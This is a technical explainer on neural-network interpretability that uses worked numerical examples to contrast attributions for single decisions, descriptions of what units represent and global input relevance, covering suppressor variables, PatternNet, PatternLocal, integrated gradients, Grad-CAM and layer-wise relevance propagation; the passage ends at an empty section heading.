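# Explaining a Neural Network's Decisions, Its Units and Its Relevant Inputs

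## The three questions and what each asks about a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished network can then recognise objects in photographs, estimate the strength of a building material or write text. Anyone with a copy of a network can read its weights, but will learn almost nothing from them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations per picture. The field that tries to describe such computations in terms a person can follow is called interpretability or explainable AI.

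People who study a trained network often want to know one of three things: why it classified a particular input as it did, what a particular unit inside it represents, or which parts of the input matter for the task. These questions call for different kinds of answer, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another. They are easy to confuse because all three seem to be about "what the network looks at".

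### What a network computes

The input to a network is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and each position in the list is one input dimension. In a photograph, an input dimension is the intensity of one colour at one pixel. In a table of patients, it is a column, such as blood pressure. A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, and the coordinates of these vectors are the input dimensions.

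The network itself consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.3 receives the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.7 and the activation falls to 0.

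Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and each unit's activation is the class score f_c(x). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With only two classes, one score and a threshold are enough.

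Training a classifier requires inputs paired with their correct answers, the targets y. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error on some examples. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with more examples.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that makes a convenient example. It is a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "airport terminal". VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Its input is usually a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 input dimensions. The last convolutional layer has 512 units. Each convolutional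 unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a map of activations. The highest value in that map can serve as the unit's activation for the whole picture.

### Why did the network classify this input as it did?

Suppose the network labels a photograph x "ski resort". An explanation of that decision is a list of scores R₁(x), …, R_d(x), called attributions, one for each input dimension. Each attribution measures how much its dimension contributed to the "ski resort" score for this photograph. For pictures, researchers usually display the attributions as a heatmap over the pixels.

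When the input has fewer dimensions, one can read the attributions as a list. Samek and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the compressive strength of concrete from eight properties of the mix, and picked one mix for which it predicted a low value. According to the attributions, the small amount of cement and below-average age lowered the prediction, while the large quantity of blast furnace slag raised it. These attributions apply only to that mix, and they help only readers who know what the input dimensions mean. Samek and colleagues concede that even slag may be too technical for people outside the trade.

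An explanation also requires choosing which output to explain. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between explaining the class the network chose, explaining some other class, and explaining why the network chose "car" and not "truck". In the last case, the natural quantity to explain is the difference f_car(x) − f_truck(x). A pixel that adds the same amount to both scores contributes nothing to this difference, even if it contributes a lot to each score.

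Interest in single decisions came fairly late. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) could name only one kind of classifier, the decision tree, that explained individual answers. Other classifiers offered what they called an ensemble view, a ranking of inputs for all the data at once. They proposed taking the gradient of the class probability at the data point being explained, which gives the slope along each input dimension. A positive entry means that a small increase in that dimension would make the class more probable. One of their applications was drug discovery, where a chemist deciding how to modify a particular compound gets little help from a ranking that covers all compounds.

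### What does this unit represent?

The answer here describes the inputs on which a unit's activation a_j(x) is high. It may be a word, a sentence or a picture, and it usually names a concept, which is a property that people can recognise in inputs.

For example, "airplane" is a good but imperfect description of unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier. The unit activates strongly on airplanes, although the training labels did not include "airplane". They did include airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways, but pictures of these places do not always contain an airplane. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs with object labels, by classifying a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This crude rule separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced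 accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on other things, so guessing gives 50%). Other units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single word describes them.

The description does not explain any decision. If a photograph contains an airplane and the network labels it "runway", unit 150 is probably active, but the "runway" score may hardly depend on that unit. Bau and colleagues had to run separate experiments, switching units off, to find out which classes depend on a unit. They contrasted their aim of finding out what a network detects with that of heatmaps, which show which parts of a picture influence its output.

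Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave this line of work its basic tool. In the first hidden layer of an image network one can display a unit's weights as a picture, but deeper units take their inputs from other units and have no such picture. So they held the trained weights fixed and searched for the input of a given overall size ρ that drives the unit hardest:

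x* = arg max a_j(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The researchers ran the search from nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same image. This gives some support to the idea that a unit has one characteristic image, though the evidence came from networks with three hidden layers and images of at most 28 × 28 pixels. The networks used for handwritten digits had learned without labels and did not classify anything, so there was no decision to explain, but it still made sense to ask what a unit represented.

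A class score is the activation of a unit in the last layer, so one can search for the picture that maximizes the ski resort score, just as one would for a hidden unit. One can also compute attributions for a hidden unit, for example to find which pixels raised the activation of unit 150 on one photograph. The two kinds of explanation differ in whether the input is fixed beforehand.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) considers tying the search for x* to a given photograph x₀ by adding a penalty proportional to ‖x − x₀‖². As the penalty grows, x* moves towards x₀ and eventually coincides with it, so the search returns the original photograph. The paper argues that one should then stop looking for a typical input and ask which features of x₀ make it representative of the class. Answering that question requires a list of scores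 for the features.

### Which input dimensions matter for the task?

The third kind of answer is also a list of scores, I₁, …, I_d, but they describe a whole data distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often, rather than a single input x. Such an explanation is global, whereas the attributions for one photograph are a local explanation. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats the distinction as a scale, where an explanation that covers a group of similar inputs, for instance, falls between the two.

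Local and global scores can differ without either being wrong. Baehrens and colleagues built a task with two input dimensions in which one class occupies a right-angled triangle. A standard method for selecting inputs correctly ranks the two dimensions as equally important overall. Both contribute to the decision near the triangle's long side and at its corners, but along each shorter side the decision depends almost entirely on one dimension. A global ranking cannot show which dimension matters along each side.

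Averaging local scores can also make an important input look irrelevant. In another of their examples, the task was to tell one species of iris, *Iris versicolor*, from two others. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so larger petals are evidence for *versicolor* over *setosa* but against *versicolor* over *virginica*. If petal size had an attribution of +2 for half of the flowers and −2 for the other half, the average would be 0, even though petal size is the most useful measurement in the data. The average of the absolute values would be 2, which reflects the importance of petal size but not the direction of its effect.

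The more serious problem is that "matter" has two meanings here. An input dimension may matter because the trained network uses it, so that changing its values makes the outputs worse. This depends on the network's weights, and a second network trained from a different starting point may use other inputs. An input dimension may also matter because it carries information about the target, so that someone who knew x_i alone could guess y better than chance. This information depends only on the data.

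A model doesn't necessarily use every informative input. If a room has two identical thermometers, a model may read only one of them, although the other is just as informative. The reverse is also possible. Neuroscientists had been training linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings which of two conditions a person was in, and then reading large weights as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain was involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013; published in *NeuroImage* in 2014) showed that a measurement channel can receive a large weight even when its activity is statistically independent of the brain process under study.

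In one of their examples, a classifier has to recognise the brain's response to a stimulus from two measurements, one taken before the stimulus and one after it. The change between them is informative, so the classifier may put large weights on both. Someone reading the weights could then conclude that the brain activity *before* the stimulus already contained information about it, although the earlier measurement only helps to subtract the background. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. More generally, the weights that extract a signal (a filter) need not resemble the trace that the signal leaves in the data (its pattern).

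Which meaning one needs depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, a device lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. Only accuracy matters here, so the device can use any channel that improves it. In the second, a surgeon must decide where to cut. A surgeon who relied on the classifier's weights could remove healthy tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue involved in it. Haufe and colleagues' mathematics covers linear models, but they held that nonlinear models, which include neural networks, have the same problem.

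### Two published divisions of the field

Surveys of interpretability divide the field differently and do not always use terms the same way. Montavon and colleagues reserve "interpretation" for turning an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at, and "explanation" for the features behind one decision. Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish the two because an explainable system must also be able to defend its actions and be audited.

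Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of deep networks into those of processing and those of representation. An explanation of processing shows why a given input led to its output, and they liken it to the execution trace of a computer program. An explanation of representation answers "What information does the network contain?", and they liken it to a description of the program's data structures. Researchers can examine a representation by layer, by unit or by directions that combine several units. Gilpin and colleagues add a third category for networks whose design makes them easier to explain.

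Samek and Müller list four types of explanation. Two of them, explanations of learned representations and of individual predictions, are familiar. The third explains model behaviour more broadly, and their example is a method that computes heatmaps for many pictures and groups similar ones. Applied to an older image classifier's "horse" pictures, the method found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The fourth type explains a model through representative training examples, so it doesn't score input dimensions or describe a unit.

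| What one wants to know | Form of the answer | Gilpin and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this input got this output | R_i(x) for one x | processing | individual predictions |
| What unit j represents | when a_j(x) is high | representation, by unit | learned representations |
| Which inputs the network uses overall | I_i over the data | processing, not separated from local explanations | model behaviour |
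| Which inputs carry information about the target | dependence between x_i and y | no category | no category |

Zhang and colleagues criticised Gilpin and colleagues for putting simple linear models that approximate a network near one input under the same heading as sets of rules extracted from a network, which usually cover all inputs. They also criticised Samek and Müller's list for mixing the kind of explanation with the range of inputs it covers. The criticism is fair, and it explains the awkward entry in the table's third row, where processing can mean one decision or all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the evidence they provide. In its scheme, attribution shows which inputs influence an output but not how the network processes them, and claims about internal mechanisms require experiments that intervene inside the network.

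The bottom row of the table is empty because it concerns the data, and these surveys cover methods for models. People still want that information and tend to look for it in explanations of models. Samek and Müller themselves argue that in the sciences it is often more important to learn which features a system uses than to have its predictions, because the features reveal something about the underlying biological, chemical or neural mechanisms. That holds only if the model uses features the mechanism affects, and Haufe and colleagues had shown six years earlier that even a linear classifier can use features the mechanism does not affect.

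## A two-input model in which the three answers differ

A linear model with two inputs can reproduce the problem that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues found in brain recordings. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) used such a model to test explanation methods designed for deep networks. They argued that a linear model is the simplest neural network, so if a method explains it wrongly, there is reason to worry about using that method on a network with millions of weights.

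### An input that only cancels noise

The model has to predict a quantity y from two measurements, x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, where e is a disturbance unrelated to y. For example, x₁ could be a microphone that picks up a speaker and a noisy fan, and x₂ a microphone that picks up only the fan. In vector form:

x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)e

Let y and e be independent with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, so the fan is louder than the speaker. Since x₂ is independent of y, the best prediction from x₂ alone is always 0, with a mean squared error of 1. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone is 0.2x₁, which lowers the error only to 0.8. With both inputs, the weights w = (1, −1) give x₁ − x₂ = y, so the error is zero.

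So x₂ is a suppressor. It becomes informative only in combination with x₁. Someone who knows that x₁ = 3 can work out from x₂ = 2 that y = 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces suppression to collider bias, an association that appears between independent causes once we know their common effect. Here y and e are the causes and x₁ is the effect.

Here w is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues call the rest of the input, (1, 1)e, the distractor. The filter has to map the pattern to 1 and the distractor to 0, and the second requirement fixes its direction. If the disturbance entered x₁ twice as strongly, so that x = (1, 0)y + (2, 1)e, the right weights would be (1, −2). Someone reading these weights might think x₂ was twice as important as x₁, although x₂ by itself would still contain no information about y.

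The same weights can also fit data in which the two inputs have swapped roles. If x₁ = e and x₂ = e − y, the filter (1, −1) still recovers y exactly, but now x₁ is the suppressor and x₂ carries the information. One therefore cannot tell from the weights alone which of the two situations the model came from.

### Function, signal and attribution

When y = 1 and e = 2 in the original data, the input is x = (3, 2) and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three things that an explanation of this output might show.

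The *function* is the operation that the model performs on its input. The gradient describes it, and for a linear model the gradient is the weight vector, here (1, −1). The *signal* is the part of the input that carries y, here (1, 0), and the distractor is the rest, (2, 2). The *attribution* is the contribution of each dimension of the signal to the output. Multiplying the weights and the signal dimension by dimension gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0) = (1, 0).

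A common alternative multiplies the weights by the whole input, which gives (3, −2).

| For x = (3, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | how the output changes when one input changes alone |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | the terms that the model adds up |
| Signal | 1 | 0 | the part of the input that carries y |
| Attribution of the signal | 1 | 0 | what that part adds to the output |

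Gradient times input is the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (2, −2) from the distractor. The distractor's two terms cancel when the model adds them, but a heatmap shows them separately, so they look like strong evidence for and against. Relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the layers, has the same weakness in its basic form. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation* (2016) that this basic form equals gradient times input in networks built from ReLU and max-pooling units. Its heatmaps were crisp on clean pictures of handwritten digits but deteriorated when they added noise to the pictures.

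Finding the signal requires data as well as weights. The pattern is how much each input changes, on average, when the model's output changes by one unit:

a = Cov(x)w / (wᵀCov(x)w)

In the example, x₁ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4, so Cov(x)w = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The denominator is 1, so a = (1, 0), as it should be. With the roles swapped, the variances are 4 and 5, and the same formula gives (0, −1).

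The difference between filter and pattern also affects how one describes a unit. The search that Erhan and colleagues introduced, applied to this model with inputs of length 1, returns x* = (0.71, −0.71), which is the filter again. The unit computes y, which appears only in x₁, but x*, taken as a description of what the unit represents, suggests a contrast between the two inputs.

### Learning the signal for every unit of a deep network

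Each unit's weighted sum is a linear model, so Kindermans and colleagues treated each unit separately, with the previous layer's activations as x and the unit's weighted sum as y. They needed a function S(x) that estimates the signal. Because infinitely many estimates reproduce the unit's output, they also needed a way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

Their quality measure ρ (rho) tests what remains after one subtracts the estimated signal from the input. If the remainder still predicts the unit's output, the estimate has missed some of the signal:

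ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is the weighting of the remainder that best predicts the output. In the two-input example, the estimate (1, 0)y leaves (e, e), which is uncorrelated with y, so ρ = 1. Assuming instead that the signal lies along the filter gives the estimate (0.5, −0.5)y. The remainder is then 0.5y + e in both dimensions, its correlation with y is 0.24, and ρ drops to 0.76. The measure cannot penalise an estimate that treats the entire input as signal, because no remainder is left to test. It is useful only for estimates that depend on the input through the unit's output.

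The best linear estimate of this kind uses the pattern formula above. ReLU complicates matters because it replaces negative sums with zero anyway, so a unit's filter only has to cancel the distractors that accompany positive sums. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also fitted a two-component estimate, with one pattern for inputs that give a positive sum and another for the rest. Writing E₊ for an average over the positive cases, the first is

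a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

Two explanation methods follow from it, and both work backwards through the network, as when computing a gradient, without changing the network itself. On the way back, PatternNet replaces each unit's weights with a₊ to produce an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution instead uses the products of w and a₊ to produce a score for each pixel.

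The researchers tried this on a VGG-16 classifier trained on ImageNet. They learned the patterns from half of the training pictures, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors, and fitted v on the other half. On the 50,000 validation pictures, the filters captured some of the signal in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Both learned estimates did much better in every layer. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimate was best in the fully connected layers. The learned estimates' advantage is unsurprising because they optimise ρ by design. The filters' poor results are more informative, because they suggest that the weights of a real image network are shaped largely by the distractors they have to cancel.

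In another experiment, they divided each picture into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them, about 16% of the picture, with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the highest attributions. The classifier's confidence should fall faster when the heatmap is better. It fell fastest by a large margin with the two-component estimate, followed by gradient times input, the filter-based estimate, the linear pattern and a random order.

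The patch experiment is good evidence that PatternAttribution finds regions the classifier needs, but those regions do not have to carry information about the class. In the two-input model, replacing the informative input x₁ with its average of zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 5, and doing the same to the suppressor x₂ raises it to 4. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the same effect for a more general two-input problem.

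### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, express the complaint about suppressors as a formal requirement. An attribution method has the *statistical association property* if it gives non-zero scores only to input dimensions that are statistically dependent on the target. It may still give zero to an informative input. In the two-input model, (1, 0) meets the requirement and (3, −2) does not.

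Their medical example has the same structure. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Typical blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary for a 75-year-old may be high for a 25-year-old, and a good model will use age to correct for this. An attribution method may then assign high importance to age, and a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that age is associated with the disease.

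Haufe and colleagues list the methods that give credit to suppressors:

- the gradient, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input), relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input
- permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across the data, and pixel flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels
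- Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs, and the two versions of their popular approximation SHAP
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of an input
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision

For Shapley values, the result can depend on what quantity one divides among the inputs.

Much of this list rests on formulas that Wilming and colleagues derived for two inputs with correlated normal noise. In one of their illustrations, the informative input has noise of variance 0.8, the suppressor has variance 0.5, and the correlation is 0.8. The best classifier then gives the suppressor a weight about 1% larger in magnitude than the informative input's, so keeping only the top-ranked input would not help, because that input is the suppressor.

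The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero in that problem. So do methods based on the model's average output among all cases that share a value of one input. In the two-input model, these methods give x₂ zero because the average of x₁ − x₂ is 0 among all cases with x₂ = 2, and likewise for every other value of x₂.

These derivations show that the error can occur, but not how often it distorts explanations of real models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

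### Whether the model depends on the suppressor

One reply is that the model does depend on x₂. If x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ falls from 2 to 1, the output rises from 1 to 2. An engineer who disconnected the second microphone because the attribution (1, 0) gave it a score of zero would see the output rise from 1 to 3. A faithful account of the model should therefore give x₂ a non-zero score. On this view, (3, −2) is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about the disease or the brain.

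In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. They compare two versions of Shapley values. One breaks the correlations between inputs and credits only those the model uses, while the other keeps the correlations and can credit inputs the model doesn't use.

In one experiment with a model of loan defaults, hypothetical applicants set up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking came from the version that follows the model than when it came from the version that follows the data. In another experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the version that follows the data found more of the 40.

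Neither experiment settles the dispute about suppressors. The loan test measured the risk that the model predicts, and an applicant who changes a suppressor may lower that risk without becoming more likely to repay. In the gene test, the advantage came from spreading credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had left out, which is a different problem. For x = (3, 2), the version that follows the model gives (3, −2), while the other gives (0.8, 0.2) if y and e are normally distributed. So even an attribution that is "true to the data" in this sense credits the suppressor.

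Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" an input. The engineer changed x₂ while holding x₁ fixed. But when the fan gets louder, both microphones register it, and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Across the data, the output is independent of x₂ because the model subtracts it.

This matters when x₂ is a protected attribute, such as sex in a hiring model. A non-zero weight may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input. In the second case, deleting the attribute can do harm. Without x₂, the best linear model is 0.2x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.89 with x₂.

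The two sides use different meanings of "matter". Defenders of (3, −2), like the engineer, ask what the model does with its inputs. Defenders of (1, 0), like the doctor, ask which inputs vary with the quantity the model recovers. Haufe and colleagues also mention a developer who wants to find and remove unused inputs. That developer should not rely on a method with the statistical association property, because its zero for x₂ would suggest that x₂ can be removed, even though the model's accuracy depends on it.

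The pattern can also mislead when the model is poor. A model with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, which is independent of y, but the formula gives a = (5, 4)/5 = (1, 0.8), so x₂ still gets a high score. Its score was zero in the earlier calculation only because that model had learned to cancel the noise.

### PatternLocal and nonlinear models

A nonlinear model can use an input differently in different regions, so one pattern for the whole dataset will not do. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, computes a new pattern for each input it explains. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near that input, such as the one LIME produces. It then takes the training examples, gives more weight to those nearby, and measures how their input dimensions vary with the approximation's output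 ỹ:

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ stabilises the result when there are few examples nearby.

The small test case has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, and the ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, this is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor x₃ as much credit as x₁. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0).

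That zero is exact only if the inputs vary together near the chosen point as they do in the whole dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood, they vary almost equally and independently, so the method scores every input, including the suppressor, in proportion to the gradient. This case also shows a gap in the statistical association property. None of the three inputs is associated with the target on its own, so under the strict definition a method must not credit x₁ or x₂ either, even though together they carry information about the target.

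Gjølbye and colleagues then used a benchmark of 40,000 synthetic pictures in which a network classifies Tetris-like shapes against background noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated and turns parts of the background into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. When the researchers replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the combination task, the other methods got worse but PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if it corrects for suppressors. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model.

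The results on brain scans were weaker. The scans contained artificial lesions at known positions, and a network classified the lesions as compact or irregular. The distance in the table measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, so lower values are better.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share of attribution outside the lesions, scores above 0.9 |
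|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal beat only LIME. When the researchers kept only the highest scores, it had the smallest distance, but most of its attribution still fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients placed more of its attribution inside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely between scans. The figures do not support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

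The comparison may also make PatternLocal look better than it would in practice. The researchers tuned each method's settings to match the known answers on separate validation pictures, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real diagnosis has no known answers to tune against. To use PatternLocal, they would also need representative training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing in every picture. That is realistic for standardised medical scans but much less so for ordinary photographs.

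## Explaining one classification with gradients and relevance propagation

PatternLocal needs training data as well as the network it explains. The attribution methods that people use most often on neural networks need only the network and one input. They start from a class score and work backwards to the input dimensions, and they differ in what they do at each unit on the way. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is large enough to show the differences:

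h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so the score is f = 5.

### Gradients

Both hidden units are active at this input, so ReLU changes nothing and the network behaves like the linear function 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is therefore (3, −1). A small increase in x₁ raises the score three times as much as the same increase in x₂ lowers it.

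Multiplying each slope by its input gives (6, −1), which sums to the score of 5, whereas the slopes alone do not. In any ReLU network without biases, these products sum exactly to the score.

The gradient only describes how a function behaves close to the input. For example, g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x zero relevance, even though g would be 0 if x were 0. Researchers call this saturation.

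### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to average the gradient over a straight line that leads from a baseline x′ to the input. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance that each input dimension travels:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which correctly equals the change in output.

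The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness that follows from the chain rule. As α increases from 0 to 1, f changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i, and integrating this rate gives the total change in f. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a finite sum. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) uses 32 steps, which takes 32 gradient computations instead of one.

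For the two-unit network with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients also gives (6, −1). Shrinking both inputs by the same factor does not switch either hidden unit off, so the gradient is the same along the whole line. This holds for every ReLU network without biases, so integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input in these networks.

A different baseline gives different attributions. If x′ = (0, 2), the score at the baseline is 2, and h₁ stays at zero for the first two thirds of the way to (2, 1). The average gradient is (5/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by the changes in the inputs, 2 and −1, gives attributions of (3.33, −0.33), which sum to 5 − 2 = 3. Both sets of attributions are valid because they explain the change in score from different baselines.

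The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Every black pixel then gets an attribution of zero because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the pixel is part of a black cat. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list alternatives such as the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the picture. They argue that every attribution method involves such choices and that studies should report them. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

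### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the pixels and explains the score at the last convolutional layer, where each unit k has a coarse map of activations A_k(p) over positions p. It averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of a map to get one weight per unit, and then adds up the weighted maps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂f_c/∂A_k(p)

G(p) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

Suppose there are two units and four positions. One unit has activations (3, 0, 0, 1) and weight 0.5, and the other has (0, 2, 0, 1) and weight −1. The weighted sum is (1.5, −2, 0, −0.5), and setting the negative values to zero gives the heatmap (1.5, 0, 0, 0). The second position holds strong evidence against the class, but in the heatmap it looks the same as the third, where neither unit is active.

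The maps are also small. In VGG-16 they have 14 × 14 positions, so each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. At this resolution, a map can separate a dog from the sofa it is lying on but can't show which part of the dog's ear mattered.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. The basic rule is

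R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In the two-unit network, the output has relevance 5. Since 2h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, h₁ receives 2 and h₂ receives 3. The sum inside h₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, so x₁ receives 2/1 of h₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1/1. The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 1 = 3, so x₁ receives 2/3 of h₂'s relevance and x₂ receives 1/3.

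| Hidden unit | Relevance | Basic rule: x₁ | Basic rule: x₂ | Positive contributions only: x₁ | Positive contributions only: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, as it must in a ReLU network. It can also produce large opposing scores from a unit that adds little to the output. At x = (2, 1.99), h₁ is only 0.01 and adds 0.02 to the score, but the basic rule passes 4 to x₁ and −3.98 to x₂. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1 in the hidden layer, the scores that h₁ passes on shrink to 0.364 and −0.362, but a little relevance is lost at each unit.

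The gamma rule instead favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ max(0, w). With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the right-hand columns of the table, where only positive contributions count. Alber points out that LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backprop all give the positive-only rule for layers with positive inputs and outputs, such as the inner layers of VGG-16.

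The score of x₂ changes sign between the two rules because x₂ affects the hidden units in opposite ways. It lowers h₁, which reduces the output by 2, and raises h₂, which adds 1. The basic rule counts both effects. The positive-only rule drops the −2 and keeps the +1, and x₁ receives less from h₁ because there is no negative share to offset. With the gamma rule, the score of x₂ changes sign at γ = 0.5, where the attributions are (5, 0).

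Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 5 to 6, so x₂ counts against the class, and reading its +1 as support would be a mistake. However, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 1, a drop of 4 rather than 6, because h₁ cannot fall below zero. Removing the inputs one at a time gives (4, −1), and neither rule matches both numbers.

Samek and Müller consider it a strength of LRP that users can adjust how much negative evidence an explanation shows. This adjustment helps produce readable heatmaps, but here it reverses the conclusion about x₂. If the inputs are non-negative and the class score is positive, the positive-only rule cannot produce a negative attribution.

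### What the Taylor expansion justifies

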